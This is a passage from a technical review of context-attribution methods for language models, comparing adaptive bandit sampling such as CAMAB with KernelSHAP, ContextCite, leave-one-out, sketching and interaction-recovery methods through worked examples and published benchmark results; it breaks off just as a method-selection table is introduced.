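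The proof needs weaker assumptions, mainly that a small model orders any two features correctly more than half the time. In simulations with 500 features, RAMPART ranked the top ten more accurately than standard importance scores or the same method without halving. The theoretical gain from halving is modest, since with five rounds and the same order of total work, the bound on the failure probability falls from δ to 0.7δ. Like Thompson Variable Selection, RAMPART gets a separate result for every feature in each model it trains, which a single ablation query doesn't provide.

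### Forty queries for twenty segments

The savings from these methods were measured in experiments with hundreds to hundreds of thousands of evaluations, and Neuron Shapley used millions. With 40 queries and 20 segments, using a separate pair of queries for each sample gives one sample per segment. CMCS completes one round and has 19 queries left over. One sample gives no estimate of variance, so a bandit rule has no confidence intervals to compare. CMCS@K starts with 30 full rounds in the published experiments, which with 20 segments would take 630 queries before the first greedy choice.

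In the footbridge article, one sample is enough to give sentence 9 its exact score, but sentences 4 and 13 can each get a zero and look no different from the sentences about tolls. The table gives the chance that this happens to at least one of them, counting only complete rounds. Each random order takes 19 queries, after two initial queries for the empty and full contexts.

| Queries | Separate pairs | CMCS | Random orders |
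|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 60 | 75% | 39% | 25% |
| 100 | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| 210 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Random orders do unusually well here because one copy of the year always comes before the other and gets the credit, but they still miss one of the top three sentences half the time at 40 queries. A linear surrogate fitted to 40 random half-subsets would usually find all three, because each query tests all 20 sentences at once. It would estimate every weight with a standard deviation of about 0.16, while the gap between the useful and irrelevant sentences is at least 0.6.

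For small budgets, choosing whole subsets adaptively therefore looks more promising than treating each sentence as an arm. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, model V with a Gaussian process and query the subset that should reveal most about the Shapley values. They found that at low budgets this consistently needed fewer evaluations than earlier methods in tasks such as measuring feature importance by retraining a model. Refitting the Gaussian process after every query is slow, so Rundel and Witter (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, refit it only occasionally and model only the part of V that affects Shapley values. Given equal total computing time, their method beats non-adaptive ones when a few thousand evaluations are enough and each takes at least a tenth of a second. The hosted language model in Pan and colleagues' timing test took about three times that long per query.

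## How the choice of queries changes the scores

Choosing subsets adaptively can change the scores themselves as well as their precision. When segments interact, no linear surrogate fits every subset, so the best weights depend on which subsets the user queried. Two methods that query different subsets can therefore reach different scores, even with unlimited queries.

### Two segments that interact

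Suppose an answer depends on only two segments, and the user keeps each segment independently with probability p. Let V be 1 when the kept segments support the answer and 0 when they don't. The best linear weight of the first segment is then the average V when that segment is kept minus the average V when it is removed.

If either segment alone is enough, V is always 1 when the first segment is present. When the first is absent, V is 1 only if the second is present, so V averages p and the first segment's weight is 1 − p. If the answer needs both segments, V averages p when the first is present and is 0 when it is absent, so the first segment's weight is p.

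| How the user chooses queries | Weight of each segment if either suffices | Weight of each segment if the answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| half the queries at p = 0.5, half at p = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| *Leave-one-out score, for comparison* | 0 | 1 |
| *Shapley value, for comparison* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.5, the weights equal the Shapley values, which are the same in both cases. At p = 0.9, the weights are close to the leave-one-out scores because the other segment is nearly always present.

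*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves the general rule for any number of segments. The average of V is a function of the probabilities of keeping each segment, and a segment's best linear weight is the derivative of that function with respect to the segment's own probability. When either of two segments suffices, the function is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, so the first segment's weight is 1 − p₂. If all the segments share one probability p, averaging a segment's weight over every p from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value.

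At p = 0.5, the weight is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It equals the Shapley value for two duplicates but not for more. The seven copies of the year in the first section each have a Shapley value of 0.2. Under random half-subsets, the best linear weight for each would be 1.4/64, or about 0.02, because a copy matters only when the other six are all absent. KernelSHAP's scores for these sentences would therefore be about nine times those from Cohen-Wang and colleagues' sampling. Each method still has a fixed target, which the user can work out before the first query.

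### A target that moves during the run

CAMAB's target changes as it runs. It starts by keeping every segment with probability 0.5, then keeps the segments that look helpful more and more often. It fits one regression to all the queries, so its scores mix several targets, as in the fourth row of the table.

In the footbridge article, sentence 9 has a weight of 0.6 however the user samples, because its effect doesn't depend on the other sentences. Sentences 4 and 13 each have a weight of 1.4 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of keeping the other. They rank above sentence 9 only while p is below 57%. If CAMAB left out each of them in 7 of 40 queries, independently of the other, their weights would be about 0.25 and sentence 9 would come first, whereas KernelSHAP would put it third. The two methods would disagree about the most important sentence even without sampling error.

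The two duplicates can also get different scores. If CAMAB keeps sentence 4 in 90% of queries and sentence 13 in 50%, the best weight is 0.7 for sentence 4 and 0.14 for sentence 13. The higher score makes CAMAB more likely to keep sentence 4, which holds down the score of sentence 13. With different early draws, sentence 13 could get the higher score instead.

Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a feedback loop of this kind in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*. In each round, an algorithm receives a number, either −4 or 1, and then chooses between two arms. One arm gives an average reward of 1/2 and the other 1/12, whatever the number is. The algorithm wrongly models each arm's reward as a slope times the number, with no constant term.

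The best-fitting slope for the better arm depends on when the algorithm pulls it. If 99% of its pulls come when the number is 1, the slope is about 0.41. That slope predicts a high reward at 1 and a very low one at −4, so the algorithm keeps pulling the arm almost only at 1. If 99% of the pulls come at −4, the slope is about −0.12, and the algorithm likewise keeps favoring −4. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds, the estimated slopes clustered around two values, and chance early in a run determined which one it approached. When the choices were random, the estimates formed a single cluster.

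Drifting towards leave-one-out scores can be an advantage. Pan and colleagues test a ranking by removing its top segment, and the leave-one-out ranking is by definition the best possible on this test. When an answer needs two facts, as many do in the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, keeping helpful segments raises the weights of both facts from 0.5 towards 1, so they stand out more from irrelevant sentences. CAMAB could therefore do better on the removal test without estimating Shapley values more accurately.

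### What the precision matrix records

Pan and colleagues argue that CAMAB's precision matrix makes up for the linear model's inability to represent interactions. In their case study, described in the second section, two sentences about Huernia had a posterior correlation of +0.18 after 200 queries on 11 segments. The matrix records only which subsets CAMAB queried, so the values of V could have affected this correlation only by changing which subsets CAMAB queried later.

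That indirect route detects interactions poorly. A positive correlation makes the drawn weights of two segments more likely to have the same sign, so CAMAB becomes more likely to keep both or remove both. This pushes the correlation back towards zero, whether the segments are duplicates, need each other or don't interact. The values affect how often each segment appears, so an interaction might affect the matrix, but nothing in the algorithm makes the sign or size of that effect match the interaction's.

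Another weakness of the case study is that its correlation depends heavily on a few queries. Human annotators had marked one of the two Huernia sentences as a supporting fact, and it had one of the two highest segment scores. CAMAB rarely removes such high-scoring segments, so few queries removed this one.

Four queries would test for substitution directly. The user runs the full context, the context without each sentence in turn, and the context without both. The interaction is

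V(both) − V(first only) − V(second only) + V(neither),

where the rest of the context stays in place. It is negative for substitutes and positive for segments that need each other. For sentences 4 and 13 of the footbridge article it is −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4.

A surrogate can also include a term for every pair of segments. With 11 segments, this takes 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 parameters, so the 200 queries in the case study could have been used to estimate all the pairwise interactions. With 20 segments, it takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 parameters, and with 40 segments, it takes 821. A budget of 20 to 100 queries is far too small to determine that many parameters without a strong assumption that most are zero.

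On the footbridge article, only one of the 190 pairwise terms would be nonzero. With a term of −1.4 for sentences 4 and 13, the surrogate would be exact, and its parameters would no longer depend on which subsets the user queries. The user would still need a rule for dividing the −1.4 between the two sentences. The Shapley value divides it equally, which gives each sentence 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. A third copy of the year would require a term for three sentences at once. CAMAB would also become harder to run, because the best subset for a set of drawn weights would no longer be the segments with positive weights.

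### Averages that come out too low

Adaptive choice can bias scores even when there is no misfit. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and a player pulls it once, then pulls again only after a win. Half of such players end with an average of 0, a quarter with 1/2 and a quarter with 1. The mean of these averages is 0.375, although the machine pays 0.5 on average. The mean is too low because a second pull can lower the average of a player who wins first, but a player who loses first stops before another pull can raise theirs.

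Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of this bias for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest sum of its average so far and a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. For an arm with standard deviation σ, the expected error after T rounds, measured in standard errors, is approximately

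−(1 − 1/m) · σ / √(2 ln T),

where m is the number of arms tied for best. For an arm that is not among the best, the factor (1 − 1/m) becomes 1.

The bias matters most for tied arms. An inferior arm gets so few pulls that its ordinary sampling error is much larger than its bias, and a single best arm has almost no bias. In an example with three tied arms and 1,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly finds an arm's pay-out too low 6.8% of the time. With 10,000 rounds, the rate falls only to about 6.6%. Two-sided tests are much less affected, because the excess errors on one side offset the shortfall on the other.

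In attribution, this kind of bias can arise in methods that keep a separate average for each segment, as the Shapley bandits of the previous section do. Duplicates such as sentences 4 and 13 are exactly tied. These methods concentrate their samples near the border of the top k rather than on the highest scores, so their estimates can be too high or too low. If the first few samples of sentence 4 all return 1.4, the method may place it inside the top k and stop sampling it while its estimate is twice its Shapley value. If the first few samples of sentence 13 all return 0, the method may drop it with an estimate of 0. The estimates therefore tend to exaggerate the gap between the segments inside the top k and those outside. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't cover these sampling rules, and they leave Thompson sampling and linear bandits to future work.

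A Bayesian regression is less prone to this problem. If its model and prior are correct, the posterior is valid under any rule for choosing queries that uses only earlier results and random draws. V also gives nearly the same value when a query is repeated, so there is little random noise that could make a segment look bad in CAMAB's results. CAMAB's main problem is the misfit, which makes the target depend on the queries.

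### Allocations that vary between runs

Two runs of the same bandit algorithm can distribute their pulls very differently. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) ran Thompson sampling on two identical arms that each gave a reward half the time. Over 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds, the number of pulls of the first arm covered almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. If a fair coin had chosen the arm in each round, that number would have had a standard deviation of only 35.

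Chen and Lu prove that low regret makes some of this variation unavoidable. For any algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero, the worst-case regret over T rounds times the worst-case standard deviation of an arm's pull count is at least a constant times T^(3/2). An algorithm with the lowest possible worst-case regret, of order √T, must therefore have pull counts whose standard deviation is proportional to T in the worst case.

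To achieve low regret, the algorithm must quickly abandon an arm that is slightly worse than another. It can't distinguish such an arm from an equally good one, so it sometimes abandons an equally good arm too. The variation is therefore greatest when arms are nearly equal. A larger exploration bonus in UCB1 reduces the variation but increases regret.

For Shapley bandits, this suggests that two features with similar scores could get very different numbers of samples, although the theorem concerns algorithms that maximise reward. It doesn't apply directly to CAMAB either, because CAMAB can keep two equally good sentences in the same query. But CAMAB can still keep irrelevant sentences at very different rates. Suppose the misfit acts like random noise with the variance that CAMAB assumes. The posterior mean for a sentence about tolls is then typically about one posterior standard deviation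 above or below zero. CAMAB keeps the sentence 84% of the time if the mean is one standard deviation above zero, and 16% of the time if it is one below. Across many runs, the chance of keeping the sentence is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

The footbridge misfit has a variance of about 0.12, much larger than the assumed 0.01. While sentences 4 and 13 still vary between queries, the chance of keeping a given toll sentence would be above 98% or below 2% in more than half of all runs. CAMAB still keeps about half of the toll sentences overall, but not the same ones in each run. This variation is harmless if the toll sentences have no effect, but it matters for segments that interact, because the weight of each depends on how often the other is present.

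### BayesLIME's check for bias

Slack and colleagues tested whether BayesLIME gives a different explanation with focused sampling, which favours queries with uncertain predictions, than with random sampling. After about 1,000 queries in the bulldog test from the fifth section, the absolute differences from reference scores based on random perturbations added up to about 0.06, an average of 0.003 for each of the 20 image regions. This test therefore showed no sign of a meaningful bias.

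This is good evidence for focused sampling but not for Thompson sampling. The uncertainty of a prediction doesn't depend on whether a region seems helpful, so each region appears in about half of the queries and the quantity being estimated hardly changes. CAMAB, however, selects segments because they seem helpful, and Pan and colleagues don't report a similar comparison with a fit to many random subsets.

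### Random queries and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to choose some of the queries at random. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest this for active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people label. The algorithm picks an example uniformly at random with a small probability and otherwise follows its usual rule.

Adding some random queries does not by itself restore the target weights. Suppose either of two segments suffices, and a method keeps each segment with probability p = 0.5 in a fifth of its queries and p = 0.9 in the rest. An ordinary regression on all the queries gives each segment a weight of 0.27, which is closer to the target of 0.5 than the 0.1 it would get from queries at p = 0.9 alone, but still well below it.

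Reweighting corrects the remaining bias. Each query gets a weight proportional to its probability under the intended distribution divided by the probability that the method would choose it. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) used such weights to train classifiers, with safeguards against high variance. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for choosing from a fixed pool without repeats, and proved that these weights remove the bias as long as every remaining candidate has some chance of being chosen. The weights improved parameter estimates in linear regression but could harm neural networks, where the bias sometimes helped by reducing overfitting. Attribution with a linear surrogate resembles the linear regression case.

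However, the weights are themselves a source of variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. Suppose CAMAB now always keeps sentences 4, 9 and 13 and keeps each toll sentence half the time. The user makes 40 queries, eight of them random. Only one in eight random subsets contains all three useful sentences, but on average 82.5% of the 40 queries do, so each query that contains them gets a weight of 0.125/0.825 = 0.15. Every other query gets a weight of 5. By the usual measure, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 40 queries are equivalent to about nine random ones, so the 32 adaptive queries have added the equivalent of about one random query.

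Reweighting also requires the probability of each chosen subset. For CAMAB, this is the probability that 20 correlated normal draws have a particular pattern of signs, which has no simple formula. Guo and Xu add that weights alone don't make confidence intervals reliable. In their two-arm example, the reweighted estimates targeted the right quantity but weren't normally distributed, because the algorithm behaved differently from run to run. They recommend a fixed minimum probability for every action, and rules whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimates. They tested reweighting on simulated bandits and a simulation based on mobile-health trial data, and Farquhar and colleagues tested their version on active learning. Neither group tested it on attribution.

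### A final refit and repeated runs

A user can also use adaptive queries only to find candidates, then score the candidates on new random subsets. With a budget of 60 queries, a user could use 20 for the search and 40 for the scores. If the search found sentences 4, 9 and 13, a surrogate with only those three weights would estimate each with a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.16 for a surrogate with all 20 weights. The earlier choices can't bias the new results, and the user chooses the distribution of the subsets in advance. But a segment that the search misses gets no score, as would happen to sentence 13 after the six-query search in the first section.

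Pan and colleagues don't test such a refit, because CAMAB computes its scores from all its queries. The closest attribution method that has been tested is StableSHAP, which discards the earlier samples for a pair of features before testing their order again. However, Goldwasser and Hooker tested it on tabular data and with far larger query budgets.

Repeating the whole explanation shows how much the scores depend on chance. Chugh and colleagues' stability scores for EAGLE measure the same thing. Slack and colleagues note that earlier researchers had averaged several explanations to make them more stable, which took a lot of computation. Averaging reduces the effect of differences between runs but not of a drift that they share. If every CAMAB run moves towards leave-one-out scores, so does the average. Three runs of 40 queries also use as many queries as 120 random subsets, which would estimate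 every weight in the footbridge article with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the target would stay fixed.

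## Adaptive, uniform and Shapley sampling at equal budgets

Theory does not settle whether adaptively chosen subsets outperform the same number of subsets drawn from a fixed distribution. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving CAMAB, KernelSHAP and ContextCite equal query budgets and comparing the sentences each method ranked highest.

### Benchmarks and metrics

The experiments used three benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document, with irrelevant documents mixed in. CNN/DailyMail involves writing short summaries of news articles, and TyDi QA involves answering questions about Wikipedia articles. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 42, 32 and 166 sentences per context, respectively, in their own samples of these benchmarks. Two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, produced the answers. Random scores served as a lower bound.

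Both metrics measure the effect of removing the k highest-scoring sentences from the full context. The log-probability drop is the resulting fall in V. For BERTScore, the model writes a new answer without those sentences, and the score measures how close it is in meaning to the original. A lower BERTScore is better here because removing the right sentences should change the answer.

For the footbridge article, the best ranking under the first metric depends on k. Removing sentence 9 lowers V by 0.6, while removing sentence 4 alone has no effect, so the leave-one-out ranking is best at k = 1. Removing sentences 4 and 13 together lowers V by 1.4, so the Shapley ranking is best at k = 2.

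### ContextCite's random ablations

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) keeps each sentence with probability one half in every query, then uses the lasso to fit a linear surrogate to the answer's log-odds. The lasso penalty, of strength 0.01, sets many weights to exactly zero, so ContextCite can work with fewer queries than sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure to score individual tokens.

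In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on these benchmarks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity with 32 random subsets. They didn't test KernelSHAP. They scored one sentence of the response at a time, whereas Pan and colleagues score the whole response. A whole response usually draws on more of the context, so the lasso, which tends to give only a few nonzero weights, suits it less well.

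### HotpotQA at 20 to 100 queries

The table shows the effect of removing the top three sentences on HotpotQA, with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the model.

| Queries | Drop, CAMAB | Drop, KernelSHAP | BERTScore, CAMAB | BERTScore, KernelSHAP | BERTScore, ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 | 0.464 | 0.598 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.537 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.418 | 0.444 | 0.529 |
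| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.429 | 0.440 | not reported |

CAMAB does slightly better with 40 queries than KernelSHAP does with 60. At 100 queries, KernelSHAP has the larger drop for the top three and top five sentences, while CAMAB has the larger drop for the top one (0.526 against 0.520). CAMAB also still has the better BERTScore at 100 queries, but that score worsened between 60 and 100 queries by as much as its remaining lead over KernelSHAP.

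Pan and colleagues take the results at 20 queries as evidence that adaptive exploration is efficient. In a context of about 40 sentences, however, CAMAB's first 20 queries are close to random, so adaptive choice can hardly explain the largest lead in the table. The regression is a more likely cause, because 20 queries can't determine 40 weights without a further assumption, and CAMAB's prior supplies one from the start. Pan and colleagues don't state which assumption their version of KernelSHAP makes. ContextCite also queries random subsets, but its lasso assumes most weights are zero, and at 20 queries it had a better BERTScore than KernelSHAP on HotpotQA, though not on the other two benchmarks.

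ContextCite then barely improved as the budget tripled. Pan and colleagues suggest that the lasso needs more queries, but if a shortage of queries were the main problem, tripling the budget should have helped more.

### Summaries, Wikipedia articles and a second model

At 40 queries, removing the top three sentences lowered V by these amounts:

| Benchmark and model | CAMAB | KernelSHAP | ContextCite | Random |
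|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.591 | 0.062 |
| CNN/DailyMail, LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.801 | 0.224 |
| TyDi QA, LLaMA | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.579 | 0.240 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.107 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Qwen | 0.998 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.330 |
| TyDi QA, Qwen | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.719 | 0.269 |

Pan and colleagues say CAMAB and KernelSHAP are within 1% of each other on news summaries with LLaMA. That holds for five of the six measurements, but for the top five sentences CAMAB's drop is 8% larger (1.129 against 1.041). They say the methods nearly tie because news articles put key information at the beginning and end, which lets every method converge quickly. The Qwen results don't fit this explanation, because CAMAB's drop on summaries is 7 to 12% larger than KernelSHAP's and the two methods nearly tie on TyDi QA instead.

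The TyDi QA result also fits poorly with the idea that CAMAB's lead comes from its prior. If the contexts were as long as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' sample, each method had to score about 166 sentences with 40 queries, and the prior should have mattered most there. Yet KernelSHAP came within about 1% of CAMAB. Perhaps Pan and colleagues used shorter contexts, or their version of KernelSHAP also sets most weights to zero.

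Small differences are hard to judge because the paper gives no standard errors. It also gives conflicting sample sizes, 10,000 examples per benchmark in the main text and 1,000 in the appendix. The HotpotQA results at 40 queries match to three decimals in the main table and an appendix table based on 1,000 examples, so 1,000 is probably right. If the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples, its average over 1,000 examples would have a standard error of about 0.01. KernelSHAP's lead of 0.011 at 100 queries would then be about one standard error, and CAMAB's lead of 0.062 at 40 queries would be more than six.

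### Agreement with human labels

HotpotQA has human labels for the sentences that support each answer. Pan and colleagues took 200 questions with at most 40 segments each and gave CAMAB and KernelSHAP 40 queries each. CAMAB's top sentence was labelled 78% of the time, compared with 68% for KernelSHAP and 5.5% for random scores. Average precision, which accounts for the whole ranking, was 0.688 for CAMAB and 0.598 for KernelSHAP.

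With 200 questions, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about four points, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The labels mark the sentences that support the correct answer, which may not be the ones that influenced the model.

### Separating the sampler from the regression

CAMAB differs from KernelSHAP in both how it chooses subsets and how it fits its regression. It shrinks all the weights towards zero and estimates the baseline along with them, while KernelSHAP measures the baseline directly and forces the surrogate to be exact for the empty and full contexts. No method in the comparison fits CAMAB's Bayesian regression to random subsets. The results therefore support CAMAB as a whole at 20 to 60 queries, but they can't show how much of its lead comes from Thompson sampling. The savings reported for SHAP@k and EAGLE don't show this either, because they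 come from much larger budgets and other measures of success.

ContextCite also differs from CAMAB in its reward. The published ContextCite algorithm needs only the probability of the answer, which token log-probabilities provide. Pan and colleagues, however, write that ContextCite needs the model's full output distribution, so they ran it on their own server and the other methods through commercial APIs.

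For long answers, using log-odds as the reward instead of V mostly changes the scale. If the footbridge answer has 20 tokens, a V of −0.2 means a total log-probability of −4 and log-odds of −3.98, and a V of −2.2 gives −44 for both, so the log-odds are almost exactly 20 times V. For a two-token answer, going from the empty to the full context would raise the total log-probability by 4.0 and the log-odds by 5.1, so the choice of reward could affect the scores.

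The missing experiment would test each sampler with each regression. For each example, researchers would collect 100 queries chosen by CAMAB, 100 random half-subsets, and separate balanced designs of 20, 40, 60 and 100 subsets that include complements. They would then fit both CAMAB's Bayesian regression and the lasso to each balanced design and to the first 20, 40, 60 and 100 queries of the CAMAB and random sets. All queries would use the same V and hosted model. The most important comparison is between CAMAB's subsets and random subsets under the same Bayesian regression.

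Such a test should also include a metric that doesn't favour leave-one-out, such as Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear datamodeling score. It adds up the attribution scores of the sentences kept in each of several new random subsets, and measures how well these sums rank the subsets by the actual probability of the answer. A method whose scores had moved towards leave-one-out values could do well on the removal test and badly on this one.

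With the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed above, about 1,800 examples would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in the drop. One set of 100 queries per example from each sampler would then take 540,000 runs, or about 51 hours at the speed Pan and colleagues measured, even with one run at a time. The smaller balanced designs would need more runs, but the regressions would not.

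### Leave-one-out at the same price

The comparison also lacks a leave-one-out baseline. In the human-label test, no context had more than 40 segments, so computing exact leave-one-out scores would have taken at most 41 runs. By definition, no method could beat leave-one-out on the log-probability drop at k = 1. CAMAB's drop for the top sentence on HotpotQA levelled off at 0.526, so leave-one-out must score at least that on the same examples. For larger k, leave-one-out could do worse than CAMAB because it gives duplicates no credit.

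AttriBoT makes leave-one-out cheaper still. Liu and colleagues combine three shortcuts:

- **Caching.** A run without sentence 9 begins with the same eight sentences as the full context, so the model can reuse its stored calculations for them. This halves the arithmetic in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Hierarchy.** The user removes whole paragraphs first, keeps only the highest-scoring ones and then tests their sentences. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
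- **Proxy models.** A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's answer. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.

Together, AttriBoT's techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster. At equal agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, AttriBoT needed orders of magnitude less compute than ContextCite. However, that test favours AttriBoT because leave-one-out scores measure a sentence's effect in the full context, while ContextCite estimates its average effect over random subsets of the context.

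The hierarchical shortcut is adaptive, since the first results determine which sentences to test. It can give strange scores when the text contains duplicates. Suppose the footbridge article has four paragraphs of five sentences, and only removing the second, which contains sentence 9, lowers V. The other three paragraphs tie, so a user who keeps two paragraphs must choose one of them. If the user chooses the first, the shortened article contains sentence 4 but not its duplicate, sentence 13. Sentence 4 then scores 1.4, although its exact leave-one-out score is zero. If the user chooses the fourth, neither copy gets a score.

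Evidence from another task suggests that random ablations and leave-one-out are fairly evenly matched. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace AI agents' actions back to the earlier step responsible, using three small models for scoring. Leave-one-out, with 41 runs on average, ranked the right step first more often than ContextCite, which used 64 runs with random ablations, for one model (45% against 42%), but less often for the other two (32% against 38%, and 34% against 37%). A gradient-based ranking using only two forward passes and one backward pass reached 57% and 54% for those two models, but only 38% for the first.

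### Sketching very long contexts

Leave-one-out requires thousands of model evaluations when a context has thousands of segments. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose number of model evaluations eventually stops growing with the length of the context. The method gives each segment a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which scales down that segment's share of the model's attention. The output is a smooth function of these weights, so its derivatives at the full context contain information about every removal.

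A single backward pass gives the first-order effect of removing each segment. The second-order effects form a matrix A, and removing segment i alone adds the diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ. Computing the whole matrix would be too expensive, but the method can compute its product with a random vector g cheaply. Multiplying entry i of that product by gᵢ gives

gᵢ · (Ag)ᵢ = Aᵢᵢgᵢ² + Σ over j ≠ i of Aᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ.

If the entries of g are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the first term averages to Aᵢᵢ and the rest average to zero. The method extends this idea to higher orders using complex random vectors. It then removes the segments with the least reliable estimates one at a time and measures their effects exactly.

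The guarantee requires stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough whatever the length of the context. For a stable function, the method estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε with a number of evaluations of order

min(n, √(ln(1/ε)) / ε).

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, no procedure can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor, even if it chooses every query adaptively and receives derivatives with each result. An ablation query returns only the value, so the bound also covers adaptive ablation methods that estimate leave-one-out scores.

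These results have little bearing on a context of 40 sentences. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the second expression is about 215, so direct removal takes fewer queries for any shorter context. The constants in the lower bound are so small that it requires only one query for 40 segments. The experiment was also a proof of concept, with 12 chunks of text and a 1-billion-parameter model. The estimated terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, but Liaw and colleagues note that 12 direct removals might have been faster.

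### Recovering a few interactions

Other methods look for groups of segments that matter together. Let yᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and −1 if it is absent. The value function of the footbridge article is then exactly

V = −0.85 + 0.35y₄ + 0.35y₁₃ + 0.30y₉ − 0.35y₄y₁₃.

Five terms of a Fourier expansion reproduce V for all 1,048,576 subsets, and the last of the five represents the duplication. The full expansion has one possible term for every group of sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on most of these terms being close to zero.

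SPEX chooses its subsets so that the possible terms fall into a few hundred bins, and the results give only the sum of the terms in each bin. When few terms are large, many bins contain just one large term. Shifting the subsets in a planned way flips that term's sign in a pattern that depends on which sentences the term involves. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the sentences even when the measurements are noisy. It then subtracts the terms it has found and searches the bins again.

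With the published settings, SPEX needs about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ n queries, or roughly 20,000 for n = 40 sentences. It predicted the effects of random ablations up to 20% better than methods that give each segment a single score. In a HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked. SPEX chooses all its subsets in advance, and Kang and colleagues suggest adaptive versions as future work.

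In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a group of segments has a large term, its smaller subgroups usually do too, as with sentences 4 and 13 above. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to random ablations, extracts the trees' Fourier terms and keeps the largest. It uses 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n queries, which is at least 768 for the HotpotQA contexts tested and would be at least 426 for 40 sentences. ProxySPEX's accuracy kept improving with more queries, while the lasso's levelled off.

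Butler and colleagues used the lasso as the baseline because earlier tests had found SHAP scores much worse at predicting the effects of random ablations, sometimes worse than always guessing the average. Pan and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with KernelSHAP above ContextCite, but their removal test measures something different. KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact for the full context, where the removal test starts, but can be far off for half-empty contexts. A removal score alone is therefore not enough to choose a method for predicting the effects of many different ablations.

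### Rounds, tokens and access

At equal query budgets, CAMAB can take longer than KernelSHAP or ContextCite because it has to wait for each result before choosing the next subset, while they can send all their queries at once. In Pan and colleagues' timing test, CAMAB took about 34 seconds for 100 queries and KernelSHAP about 37, but KernelSHAP's rate of 0.37 seconds per query suggests that its queries also ran one after another. Running 20 at a time, KernelSHAP would finish 100 queries in about two seconds if the provider kept up, and about 1,800 random queries would fit in the time CAMAB needs for 100. A batched version of CAMAB could narrow this gap by drawing several sets of weights from the same posterior and running the resulting subsets together. Batching would probably lose little in the first 20 queries, which are close to random anyway.

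When the provider charges by the token, the length of each query also matters. For 40 sentences of equal length, 40 random half-subsets contain about as much text as 20 full contexts. Leave-one-out queries contain about as much as 40, but caching cuts the text that the model has to process to the equivalent of about 20, so the two methods cost nearly the same. Caching helps random subsets much less because, on average, only one sentence precedes the first omitted sentence.

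CAMAB, KernelSHAP and ContextCite all need the model's probability for an answer that the user supplies. Pan and colleagues note that not every provider returns log-probabilities, and a provider that returns them only for newly generated text won't work either. Sketching needs access to the model's weights to compute derivatives. AttriBoT's proxy shortcut requires a smaller model that behaves like the large one.

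*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses a language model's ratings instead of log-probabilities. The model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is found by taking the highest rating in the set for each key point and adding these ratings together. A simple sorting procedure then gives exact Shapley values. For the footbridge answer, sentence 9 would get full credit for the designer, and sentences 4 and 13 would each get half the credit for the year.

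On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that each require several facts to answer, KernelSHAP used 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach similar agreement with human labels. But MaxShapley measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model, so a sentence that repeats what the model already knew would still get credit.

### Choosing a method

In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the approach under roughly the stated conditions, and "inferred" means the recommendation follows from a calculation, a theorem or the worked example.

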